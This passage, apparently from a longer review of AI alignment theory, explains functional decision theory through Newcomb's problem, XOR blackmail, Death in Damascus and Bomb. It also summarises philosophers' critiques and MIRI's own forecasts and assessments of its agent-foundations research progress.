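This reply is strongest if the benchmark stays the same, so the change between the contest's two phases matters. The reply also depends on what a failure would prove. Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he puts the chance that people can find these explanations with a reasonable amount of resources below 50%. If ARC's methods keep losing to sampling on trained networks, that will be strong evidence against the second claim but very little against the first. A funder could then reasonably stop funding the tool, even though the idea behind it might still be true.

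## What problem does functional decision theory claim to solve?

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares developed at MIRI, is meant to settle how an agent should choose when somebody has already predicted its choice. Anyone can check whether ARC's program beats sampling, but there is no comparable test for a theory of how agents should choose. Such a theory can still be judged by outside experts, because philosophers have studied rational choice for decades. FDT is the result about agents that alignment theorists have put to them most directly.

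### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known problem of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version with two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in box B if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. She has since gone away and can't change the contents.

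People who take only box B win an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while people who take both boxes win an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. But whatever is in box B, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only box B.

The two standard theories of rational choice disagree about this problem. Both tell you to choose the action a with the highest expected utility,

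Σ p(s) · u(a, s),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, and u(a, s) measures how good the result of a would be in state s. They disagree about which probability p(s) to use.

In evidential decision theory (EDT), p(s) is P(s | a), the probability of s given that you do a. The best action is the one you would be happiest to learn you had taken. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so an evidential theorist takes one box. Even weak evidence would be enough, because with these prizes taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

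In causal decision theory (CDT), p(s) is P(s | do(a)), the probability of s if you intervened to make a happen, changing only a and what it causes. Your choice can't affect what the predictor did earlier, so the probability q that box B is full is the same whether you take one box or two. Taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so a causal theorist takes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as preferring an action that produces good outcomes to one that is only a sign of them.

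### A letter about termites

EDT wins more money in Newcomb's problem, but Yudkowsky and Soares use a case called XOR blackmail to show how the theory can go wrong. You hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. Then an honest and perfectly accurate predictor sends you a letter asking for $1,000. She explains that she sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay.

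Once you have the letter, paying would prove that you have no termites, and refusing would prove that you do. An evidential theorist compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays. A causal theorist refuses, because paying doesn't get rid of termites.

Suppose 100 people hear such a rumour and one of them has termites. If they are all willing to pay, the 99 without termites get letters and pay $99,000 in total, while the other person gets no letter but still has the damage. If they all refuse, only the person with termites gets a letter, and nobody pays. The group therefore loses $99,000 by being willing to pay, without preventing any damage.

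Older discussions use the smoking lesion, an imaginary condition that causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Smoking itself does no harm, but an evidential theorist may still avoid it because it would be evidence of having the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused". If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't be a sign of the lesion. Some defenders of EDT also reply that a person who notices a craving already has that evidence, and may as well smoke. That reply doesn't help with the letter, since an evidential theorist pays even with perfect self-knowledge.

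### Choosing the output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares want a single rule by which an agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem and also refuse to pay when it gets the letter in XOR blackmail. Under their rule, the agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome.

Choosing the output of a decision function differs from choosing an action in what else would change. Imagine a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo, both working out 6,288 + 1,048 and showing 7,336. Neither affects the other, but you can infer what one shows from the other because they are computing the same thing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two such systems subjunctively depend on the function they both compute. A coincidental similarity doesn't create this dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one in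 Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

They assume that Newcomb's predictor is reliable because she has an accurate model of how you decide. Her model and your brain are then like the two calculators, while termites don't compute anything about you.

An FDT agent represents all this in a graph, with arrows from each thing to whatever depends on it. In Newcomb's problem, one point on the graph stands for the output of the agent's decision function. Arrows lead from it to the agent's action and to the prediction, and another arrow leads from the prediction to the contents of box B. The agent sets the output to "one box", follows the arrows, and finds a 99% chance that box B is full. It then does the same for "two boxes" and finds a 1% chance. In symbols, p(s) is now

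P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)),

where P is the agent's beliefs and G is the graph. The two options are worth $990,000 and $11,000, so the agent takes one box. In the termite case, arrows lead from the function to whether the agent pays and to whether the letter comes, but not to the termites, so the agent refuses.

An FDT agent doesn't believe that its choice sends a signal into the past. Its response to a prediction depends on how the prediction was made. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. An FDT agent with blue eyes then takes both boxes, because the prediction doesn't depend on its decision function.

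### Paying when there is nothing left to gain

FDT sometimes gives a different answer from both causal and evidential decision theory. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if you are going to pay her $1,000 once you get there. She can't enforce this, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether you mean it. Once in the city, a causal decision theorist would refuse because paying gains them nothing, and an evidential decision theorist would refuse because it would be bad news to learn that they had paid. The driver therefore usually leaves them both behind. An FDT agent would pay, so she usually takes them to the city. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, people who would refuse lose an average of $990,000, compared with $10,990 for people who would pay.

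Many people agree with FDT that the rescued hitchhiker should pay the driver, but fewer accept its answer to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in box B only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing box B full, will leave the $1,000 in the other box. An FDT agent who sees the million therefore takes only box B. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two cases have the same structure, and suspect that people judge them differently because of how the stories are told.

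FDT's hardest case to accept involves a blackmailer with a program that will publish a damaging secret unless you pay $1,000. Publication would cost you $1,000,000. She runs the program only if she predicts that you will pay, so people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Suppose she wrongly predicts that 9 in every 10,000 refusers will pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying. An FDT agent therefore refuses even after it receives the blackmail letter, when it knows that refusing will cost it $1,000,000. If the error rate were above 1 in 1,000, the agent would pay. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects to recommendations of this sort.

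### Death in Damascus

Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented FDT to philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*. They relied mainly on cases where they thought CDT was more obviously wrong, because philosophers are so divided about Newcomb's problem. Most of these cases come from an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus, flees to Aleppo, and finds that Death had planned all along to meet him there.

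In one version, by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Death has already predicted which city you will be in and will go there. You survive only if you are in the other one. Your life is worth $1,000 to you, and for $1 you can buy a coin whose toss Death can't predict. With the coin you have a 50% chance of living, and without it you are certain to die. But a causal theorist treats Death's location as fixed, so at least one of the two cities offers a 50% chance of survival or better, worth at least $500, while the coin is worth $499. So on the leading versions of CDT, you should not buy the coin.

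Levinstein and Soares add a case meant to be a problem for nearly every version of CDT. In it, you can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If you die there, you get to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| You go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| You stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| You climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

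An agent following causal decision theory never climbs Olympus, because Aleppo is better wherever Death is. But Death always predicts correctly, so the only outcomes that ever occur are $0 in Aleppo, $0 in Damascus and $500 on Olympus. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) climbs Olympus because $500 is the best of these.

This is a strong argument against CDT, but it doesn't show that FDT is better than EDT, because an evidential theorist also buys the coin and climbs the mountain. The case for FDT over EDT has to rest on problems like the termite letter.

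### What if a function had a different output?

Levinstein and Soares admit that the theory still lacks an account of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow from something logically impossible. This gap is important because an FDT agent has to consider what would happen if its decision function gave an output that it doesn't in fact give. A fixed function can't give a different output for the same input, any more than 6,288 + 1,048 can equal 3,159.

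The usual accounts of "if" don't help here. On Robert Stalnaker's analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a conditional is automatically true if its first part is impossible. It would be true that if the function had output "two boxes", box B would have been empty, and also true that it would have been full, so an agent couldn't use these conditionals to choose. Logical induction doesn't solve this problem either.

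MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Yudkowsky and Soares's work, points out that mathematicians often reason sensibly about what would follow from a conjecture that turns out to be false. This suggests that the problem has a solution, but nobody has written one down. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by giving the agent its graph in advance. They say that working out such a graph from observation and experiment may be the largest open problem for FDT. Judea Pearl has developed a method for doing this with causal graphs.

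*Cheating Death in Damascus* points out that there is also no theory of when two algorithms are similar enough for one to depend on the other. A perfect copy of your mind clearly depends on your decision algorithm and your eye colour clearly doesn't, but a predictor who has read your letters and talked to your friends is somewhere in between. FDT doesn't yet determine which arrows the graph should have in that case. In the published examples, the story makes the answer fairly clear, so the authors can draw the graph themselves. These examples show what FDT recommends given a graph, but not that an agent could find the right graph in a less tidy situation.

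### Richer in fair problems

The main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it get more of what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that causal theorists would pay to bind themselves in advance to taking one box, and that evidential theorists would pay for a blindfold when the boxes are transparent. But they write that "utility has primacy", and think these arguments matter only because binding or blindfolding yourself would make you richer.

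No decision theory could do best in every possible problem. For example, someone might give a million dollars to everyone who always chooses the alphabetically first option, and nothing to anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare theories only on fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. A problem in which a predictor scans people's brains and punishes people for following causal decision theory would be unfair. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons.

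Yudkowsky and Soares had not found an intuitively fair problem in which functional decision theory (FDT) loses to a rival. How much this means depends on what counts as fair, which they admit they can't define precisely. Suppose someone offers $1,000 to anyone who presses a different button from the one a copy of a certain FDT agent presses. The prize seems to depend only on behaviour, but that agent can never win it, because it always presses the same button as its copy. They consider this problem unfair but have no general rule that excludes it.

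The phrase "the dilemma at hand" also needs interpreting. When the boxes are transparent, someone who sees that box B is empty is punished for what they would have done if it had been full. The punishment is fair only if seeing an empty box and seeing a full one count as parts of the same dilemma.

The philosopher Wells has a different idea of fairness, arguing in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that wealth is evidence of rationality only when everyone has the same opportunities. In Wells's example, an observer puts the million in box B for people with blue eyes. Blue has blue eyes and takes one box every month, while Green has green eyes and takes both. Blue soon becomes far richer, but only because Blue keeps getting the chance to win a million, and Blue would be even richer after taking both boxes. Wells argues that opportunities are also unequal in Newcomb's problem, because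 box B is usually full for one-boxers and empty for two-boxers before anyone chooses.

A defender of FDT can reply that the prediction, unlike your eye colour, depends on your decision function. A causal theorist will answer that this kind of dependence gives you no control over what is already in the box. The two sides could agree on whether Newcomb's problem is a fair test only if they first agreed on what an agent controls, which the test was supposed to help them decide.

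### Judging acts or judging theories

Most academic decision theorists ask which act is rational in the situation a person is actually in. David Lewis, a leading causal theorist, gave their classic answer to the argument from wealth in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argued that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. It wasn't there when they chose, because the riches were "reserved for the irrational".

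Lewis asked whether one-boxers, too, had to accept that a predictor can make irrational people rich. He imagined a predictor who rewards whichever choice is irrational according to EDT. But once the predictor announces this, making that choice becomes good news, so EDT recommends it, which contradicts the assumption that the choice is irrational. Lewis concluded that one-boxers could consistently go on treating wealth as a sign of rationality, and he called the dispute a standoff.

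Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, explains the disagreement by comparing two experiments. In the first, the experimenter holds the prediction fixed and varies the act, and everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than they would have by taking one. In the second, the experimenter varies the decision theory that people follow and lets the predictor respond, and people whose theory recommends one box do far better. Both results are correct, so more examples of rich one-boxers won't persuade someone who thinks the first experiment is the right test.

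Greene prefers to test theories by their results, an idea older than FDT. David Gauthier proposed in 1986 that a disposition to choose is rational if no other disposition would lead to better results. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to add a single rule that gets those results without a special adjustment for each problem.

Causal theorists can accept much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they can think it rational to prepare for Newcomb's problem by becoming the kind of person who takes one box, yet still think the act itself irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to face such problems frequently, because programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. A developer chooses how a system will make decisions before anyone has predicted what it will do. A causal theorist could therefore have purely causal reasons to build an AI that takes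 one box, and still think the AI made a mistake each time it left the $1,000 behind.

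## What did academic philosophers make of it, and what does their verdict show?

Yudkowsky and Soares submitted their paper on functional decision theory (FDT) to a philosophy journal, and Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed it. The paper had already gone through one round of revisions. Schwarz recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the editors rejected the paper. In 2018 he published much of his report in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He wanted to explain why the theory has trouble gaining support in academic philosophy and, separately, why he thinks it is wrong.

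### The referee's complaints

Schwarz expects a philosophy paper to make a significant point, be clearly written, explain correctly how it relates to earlier work and support its claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one met only the first of these standards. He did not count his disagreement against it, because published papers rarely convince him either.

Part of the problem was that the paper was inconsistent about what an agent should imagine. Suppose the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent and you can see that the million-dollar box is empty. In some passages Yudkowsky and Soares write as if you would get a million by taking only that box. This is false in ordinary English, since you would get an empty box. Elsewhere they ask what would have happened if FDT recommended taking only that box, in which case the predictor would probably have filled it. Schwarz advised them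 to ask only what FDT recommends.

He also asked how an agent could work out the answer. FDT is supposed to have an output for every decision problem. When an agent imagines a different output for one problem, do the outputs for the other problems stay the same? If they don't, the agent might choose an action because of the benefits of a different action in another problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that they could easily adapt to FDT a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives causal decision theory (CDT) from simpler rules about preference and belief. Schwarz doubted this because Joyce's theorem requires an agent's probabilities to stay coherent when it imagines taking an action. An FDT agent has to imagine that a false mathematical statement is true while remaining certain of the basic arithmetic that contradicts that statement.

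The paper also left out close relatives of FDT, including Gauthier's work and Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory. It treated old objections to CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT) as if defenders of those theories had no replies. Some of FDT's supporters accept such complaints. Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, guessed in 2019 that Schwarz was completely right about the neglected literature.

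### Blackmail, twins and fathers

Schwarz rejects FDT mainly because he finds its advice insane. If a secret would ruin you and a blackmailer will keep it for $1, he thinks you should obviously pay. An FDT agent refuses, because people who would refuse are less likely to be threatened. But you have already received the threat, so you can no longer avoid it. Schwarz admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

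A user called dxu on LessWrong, a forum where many FDT supporters discuss the theory, replied that you may be a hypothetical version of the victim, whom the blackmailer is considering while deciding whether to make the threat. If so, your refusal would prevent the threat. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself.

He accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. He prefers to compare how well agents do once they are in a given problem, however they got there, though he can't prove that this test is better. By that measure, CDT agents usually do better.

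He also thinks there is another way to get most of the benefits. Suppose two identical twins face prison. If both confess, they get 5 years each, and if both stay silent, they get 1 year each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. A selfish causal theorist confesses, because this shortens her own sentence whatever her twin does. But if she cares about her twin's years in prison as much as her own, she wants to minimize their total. If her twin stays silent, the total is 2 years if she also stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is 10 either way, so staying silent is never worse. Similarly, a causal theorist with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer.

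Such an agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz doesn't mind because he thinks the situation almost never arises. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to face it often, so the disagreement is partly empirical.

In Schwarz's most original case, Procreation, having children would make you miserable, though you would rather be miserable than never have existed. You believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, so FDT tells you to have them. If a happy life is worth 100, a miserable one 10 and never existing 0, an FDT follower gets 10, while a CDT follower with the same father gets 100.

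In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, the blogger omnizoid (2023) reports that Heighn, a defender of FDT, called this unfair because it punishes people for following FDT at all. Omnizoid replies that people who take the CDT advice are still better off. Both are right about the numbers, but as in Newcomb's problem, which theory wins depends on what we hold fixed. The comparison gives everyone an FDT father. If each father instead followed the same theory as his child, the CDT fathers would have had no children, and their line would score 0 against FDT's 10.

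### The bomb in the box

The best-known critique by a philosopher is a forum post, William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). MacAskill, who says he is not much of a decision theorist, wrote it quickly to help the two communities understand their disagreement. The post's central case is called Bomb.

You are the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to predict which box you would take. If the simulation took Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if it took Left, she put nothing there. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted you would take Right, so the bomb is in Left.

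CDT and EDT both tell you to pay the $100 and live. An FDT agent compares what usually happens to people whose decision function outputs each answer. Those who take Right almost always lose $100. Those who take Left almost always find the box empty and lose nothing, but one in 10²⁴ of them burns. If you value your life at $10 million, that risk costs 10⁷/10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁷ dollars on average. The agent would take Left, even knowing the bomb is there. It would pay the $100 only if it valued its life at more than $10²⁶.

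MacAskill thinks this violates a principle that any decision theory should respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the best one. Most people who hear the case probably agree with him.

In a long reply beneath the post, Abram Demski relies on updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. By that standard Left is the better policy, and someone who burns is like a gambler who made a good bet and lost at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Demski also thinks that a decision problem should always specify how people come to face it. In Bomb, the specification makes it almost impossible for someone who would take Left to see a bomb there.

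The comparison with gambling helps explain FDT's advice but doesn't fully defend it. A gambler who has lost can't withdraw the bet, whereas you can still take Right. Demski's supporters can answer that if you are willing to take Right, the predictor will have foreseen it. That is a good reason to want to be someone who takes Left, but MacAskill can accept this and still deny that it is a reason to take Left now.

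Another commenter concedes more to MacAskill. The description of Bomb doesn't specify what the simulated version of you sees. If it sees an empty box, then seeing a bomb proves that you are the real person and the predictor made a mistake, so UDT also tells you to take Right. If it sees a bomb too, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. Someone who cares only about this particular self should still take Right, because a simulation loses nothing by taking it and a real person survives. UDT can't give that answer, because it makes an agent care about its copies as well. The commenter thinks this may be a defect in a theory for humans, who are often selfish in this way, but not in a theory for AI systems, which developers need not make selfish.

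### When do two machines run the same function?

MacAskill's other main objection is that there may be no fact about when a predictor is running your decision function. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that reverses every sign, so for 6,288 + 1,048 the first shows 7,336 and the second shows −7,336. The foreign calculator could be adding the numbers and then negating the sum, or it could be doing the same calculation as the first and writing the answer differently. That depends on whether the dash means "negative" or "positive" in its country, which nothing inside the machine determines.

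If this is right, whether the predictor ran your function depends on how someone chooses to interpret her simulation's output. An FDT agent should take one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another.

A reader of a later critique replied that the philosopher David Chalmers has a promising account of when two physical systems perform the same computation. The account is based on how the parts of each system affect one another, not on what their symbols mean, so the calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. MacAskill had anticipated this type of reply and objected that most such accounts imply that a physical process runs many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as your decision function, an FDT agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

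Even a perfect account of sameness would not cover most predictors. A predictor might rely only on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and English people two. Under FDT, you should then take both boxes, as in the eye colour case, although many people's reasons for taking one box have nothing to do with how the prediction was made. MacAskill imagines a series of predictors, each slightly more like a mind than the last. At some point in the series, FDT's recommendation must switch from two boxes to one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much.

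Demski answered that every theory has switches of this kind. If one action is worth 1 and another 0.999, a small change can reverse their order. This is true, but it hardly matters which action you take when the two are worth almost the same. FDT's switches are equally harmless only if one function can depend on another to a degree. Demski suggests that it can. Perhaps a tenth of Scots choose as they do because of a fairy tale that also influenced you, so imagining that you chose differently changes their choices but not everybody else's. Nobody has yet written down a rule for calculating such degrees.

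Demski says the difficulty of defining these dependencies would look damning if another theory could avoid it. He doubts that any can. CDT also takes a map of what depends on what as given. But scientists can often test a causal map by changing one thing and watching the others, whereas nobody can change the output of a mathematical function to see what happens.

### Acts and agents

MacAskill suspects that the two sides are answering different questions. Ethicists distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, from a decision procedure, which people use to choose. In chess, for example, checkmate decides who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows good rules of thumb. CDT and EDT are criteria for acts, whereas the argument that FDT agents get richer is about procedures.

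MacAskill therefore proposes judging everything by CDT, including acts, characters and rules. This extends the causal theorists' view that it can be rational to become a one-boxer and still irrational to take one box. Demski finds this split unstable because CDT and EDT agents who could choose a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT over their own theory, while FDT agents would keep FDT.

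This is a point in FDT's favour only if a correct theory of rational action has to recommend that people follow it. Heighn thinks it does, because the only way to do something is to be an agent who does it. omnizoid replies with the case of a predictor who creates only people who will later cut off their own legs. It may be best for you to be such a person before you exist, but once you exist, cutting off your legs gains you nothing. Philosophers had discussed such questions long before FDT. In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, for instance, it can be rational to carry out a plan even after it has stopped looking best.

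### What the journals have published

Besides *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a few journal articles by philosophers mention FDT, mostly to compare it with other theories. Kenny Easwaran cites Yudkowsky and Soares in a *Synthese* article, *A classification of Newcomb problems and decision theories*. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with David Lewis that EDT recommends managing the news, much as an ostrich hides from danger. But they deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, and point out that FDT also recommends taking one box there. They also acknowledge that FDT has its own flaws.

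*Tickles, iteration, and habits* (2026, listed on the philosophy directory PhilPeople), by Easwaran, Levinstein and Ted Shear, compares all three theories on more realistic versions of the problem. It introduces FDT as a recent competitor to CDT and EDT. These four articles are real academic attention, but they come from a small circle, since Levinstein co-wrote three of them.

Levinstein isn't a firm supporter of FDT either. An undated University of Illinois profile, *Ben Levinstein*, describes him as a proponent "on some days". A 2026 critique of FDT first counted him as the theory's only academic supporter, then corrected the number to zero.

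Some AI researchers have also taken up the theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents CDT, EDT and FDT in the same kind of diagram, which makes it easier to see where they differ but doesn't establish which is right.

### The dispute of 2026

That critique is *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which omnizoid published in June 2026 under the name Bentham's Bulldog. It repeats the Bomb case and argues that FDT is too vague to recommend anything, because nobody can say how far similar functions, such as those of two versions of an AI model, depend on each other. If only identical functions depend on each other, the similarity between the two versions doesn't count. If any correlation counts as dependence, FDT becomes a form of EDT, and an agent would let a merely correlated gene influence its choice. FDT needs a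 standard between these two, and omnizoid doubts that a suitable one exists.

*Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tries to make the theory more exact by defining what it means to intervene on a function's output. But its author draws the graph for the example, as Yudkowsky and Soares did, so an agent would still need a way to find the graph.

The critique also argues that FDT's supporters should worry they have missed something, because nearly all decision theorists who have considered FDT reject it and have explained why. One commenter replied that many of the most accomplished philosophers now work partly at AI companies and independent research groups, and that a significant share of them accept some version of FDT. The commenter gave no names or count, so readers can't check this claim.

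In July, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposed a compromise. Everyone agrees that it would help to bind yourself in advance to refusing blackmail. The post suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. People who did this would act almost exactly like FDT agents, but they could still call some of those acts irrational. Easwaran made a similar distinction in a comment, saying that CDT is right about acts and FDT is right about algorithms, and that the best algorithm sometimes outputs an irrational act.

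Not all of FDT's supporters welcomed the truce. One commenter thought it gave up the argument over what "rational" means, which mattered more than making the theory's advice easier to accept. Yudkowsky objected that a causal theorist who makes such a commitment becomes something else, known as Son-of-CDT. A comment under *Can you control the past* explains how this differs from FDT. If a predictor studied you on Monday and you make the commitment on Tuesday, the commitment can't affect her prediction, so under CDT you have no reason to apply it to her boxes. Under FDT, you take one box no matter when she made her prediction. The July post replies that hardly anyone has faced a predictor good enough for this to matter. That seems right for humans, but a developer can keep old copies of an AI and test them to predict its choices.

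*Coherent Care* argues more directly against a truce. It holds that an agent is a collection of related decisions held together by a common purpose, so one theory can't govern the single decision while another governs the whole policy. Even the commitment proposal's own author doesn't regard it as the whole truth. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the author's introduction to the series, holds that the full theory makes sense only with further assumptions about the nature of reality.

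### What did peer review measure?

In his report, Schwarz mostly judged the paper on its clarity and scholarship. He thought a journal could probably have published it after a few more rounds of revision, even though he believes its theory is false. A clearer paper on the same theory should therefore have had a chance at another journal, and Levinstein and Soares's paper was accepted. It used different cases and had a professional philosopher as co-author, so the two decisions don't conflict.

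Neither decision is strong evidence about whether FDT is true. According to Schwarz, highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. Suppose they accept 6% of papers that defend true theories and 4% of papers that defend false ones. A rejection then multiplies the odds that a theory is true by 0.94/0.96, or about 0.98, and an acceptance multiplies them by only 1.5. Journals also publish defences of both CDT and EDT, which can't both be right about Newcomb's problem.

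The informal verdict is better evidence about whether FDT is true by the philosophers' own standard, because Schwarz, MacAskill and others addressed the theory directly. But their reasons don't all carry the same weight with outsiders. The Bomb thought experiment persuades people who judge an act by what the agent knows when choosing, but FDT's supporters dispute that standard. Even if many philosophers share it, each one's agreement isn't an independent reason to accept it. The objection that nobody can say what depends on what would matter even if FDT's supporters were right about everything else, and several of them agree that the problem is unsolved.

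No referee tested whether FDT helps with designing AI, and the critics mostly treat that as a separate matter. MacAskill expects the best procedure for an AI to be messier than any of the three theories and to depend on the world and the available computing power. Schwarz would build an agent that follows causal decision theory and cares about others. A philosopher could therefore reject FDT and still advise a company to build an AI that never gives in to blackmail.

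Outside reviewers can find mistakes, unclear arguments and earlier work that a small group has overlooked, and here they did. But they can't settle a dispute about which standard to use. The referees who accepted Kosoy's papers at COLT could check her proofs whatever they thought of her plans for AI. The nearest equivalent for FDT would be a contest in which programs face copies of themselves and accurate predictors, with Schwarz's unselfish causal agent among the entrants. The contestants would have to agree on the scoring, and someone would first have to write an FDT program that could work out its own graph.

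## How do the researchers rate their own progress?

Academic philosophers judged functional decision theory as outsiders, but theorists of agency have also rated their own progress in forecasts, yearly reviews and funding requests. They know more than any referee about which approaches failed, but they also choose the standard for success.

### MIRI's forecasts

For several years MIRI forecast how much progress it would make in each research area and later scored the outcome. On its scale, 1 meant "limited" progress, 2 weak to modest, 3 modest, 4 modest to strong, and 5 "sizable". Soares made the forecasts for 2015 to 2017, and Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, took over for 2018. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives these numbers, with the forecast before each arrow and the score after it:

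| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 | 2 |
| Error tolerance | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 |
| Value specification | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 1 |

Naturalised induction is learning by an embedded agent, and Vingean reflection is reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. Error tolerance means that people can still correct an AI after making mistakes in its design. Value specification is the problem of telling an AI what to aim for.

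Garrabrant also regrouped the areas for 2018. He forecast a 3 each for embedded world-models and decision theory, and a 2 each for robust delegation (building agents that people can trust with a task), subsystem alignment (keeping an AI's parts from working against each other), and everything else.

Eight of the 15 scored forecasts were exactly right, and the average miss was 0.9 points. Forecasting 3 every time would have missed by 1.1 on average, so MIRI did only slightly better. Its main mistakes were in 2016, when it expected little progress on Vingean reflection and more on error tolerance and value specification, but the opposite happened. MIRI pointed out that the errors partly cancel in the new categories, because robust delegation combines most of these areas.

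Error tolerance and value specification, the two areas most directly about making an AI safe, never scored above 2. The high scores went to more abstract work on reasoning.

Each score mostly reflected the importance of the year's best results, so one large result counted for more than many small ones. It did not measure whether the theory would be ready before anyone built dangerous AI. The scores also left out research that MIRI did not expect to publish soon, which took up much of its effort from 2017. MIRI's 2024 review of its record did not use this scale, so it doesn't show how the 2018 forecasts turned out.

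### Failed, or too slow to matter?

MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress than expected on the research directions MIRI had announced in 2018. Soares explained why in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). The private research he was most excited about sought a new foundation for AI that would be easier to align and would not rely on gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights. He wrote that this research had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

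Agent foundations was a separate line of research that MIRI continued, so this was not a verdict on it. In a summary of the same update, MIRI (2020) named two pieces of theory, infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, as its most interesting public research of the year. Cartesian frames describe different ways of dividing the world into an agent and its environment.

In 2022 Rob Bensinger reported that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to take up themselves. When a reader was surprised, he explained that MIRI's research had produced results and was still producing them. But he said Yudkowsky and Soares expected very powerful AI so soon that they thought the results were coming too slowly to affect whether humanity survived. He added that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had checked his wording.

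Judging an approach too slow is different from judging that it failed. More time won't help an approach that fails because its idea was wrong, but the value of one that is only too slow depends on when dangerous AI arrives. Somebody who expects dangerous AI to be 40 years away could accept everything in Bensinger's explanation and still want to fund the research.

In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, mainly because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction (MIRI, 2024). In a poll of most of its researchers the previous autumn, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most mental work, was nine years away. MIRI also thought that most alignment researchers were working on topics unrelated to the core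 difficulties, or were assuming those difficulties away.

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in the same announcement. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks to support regulation.

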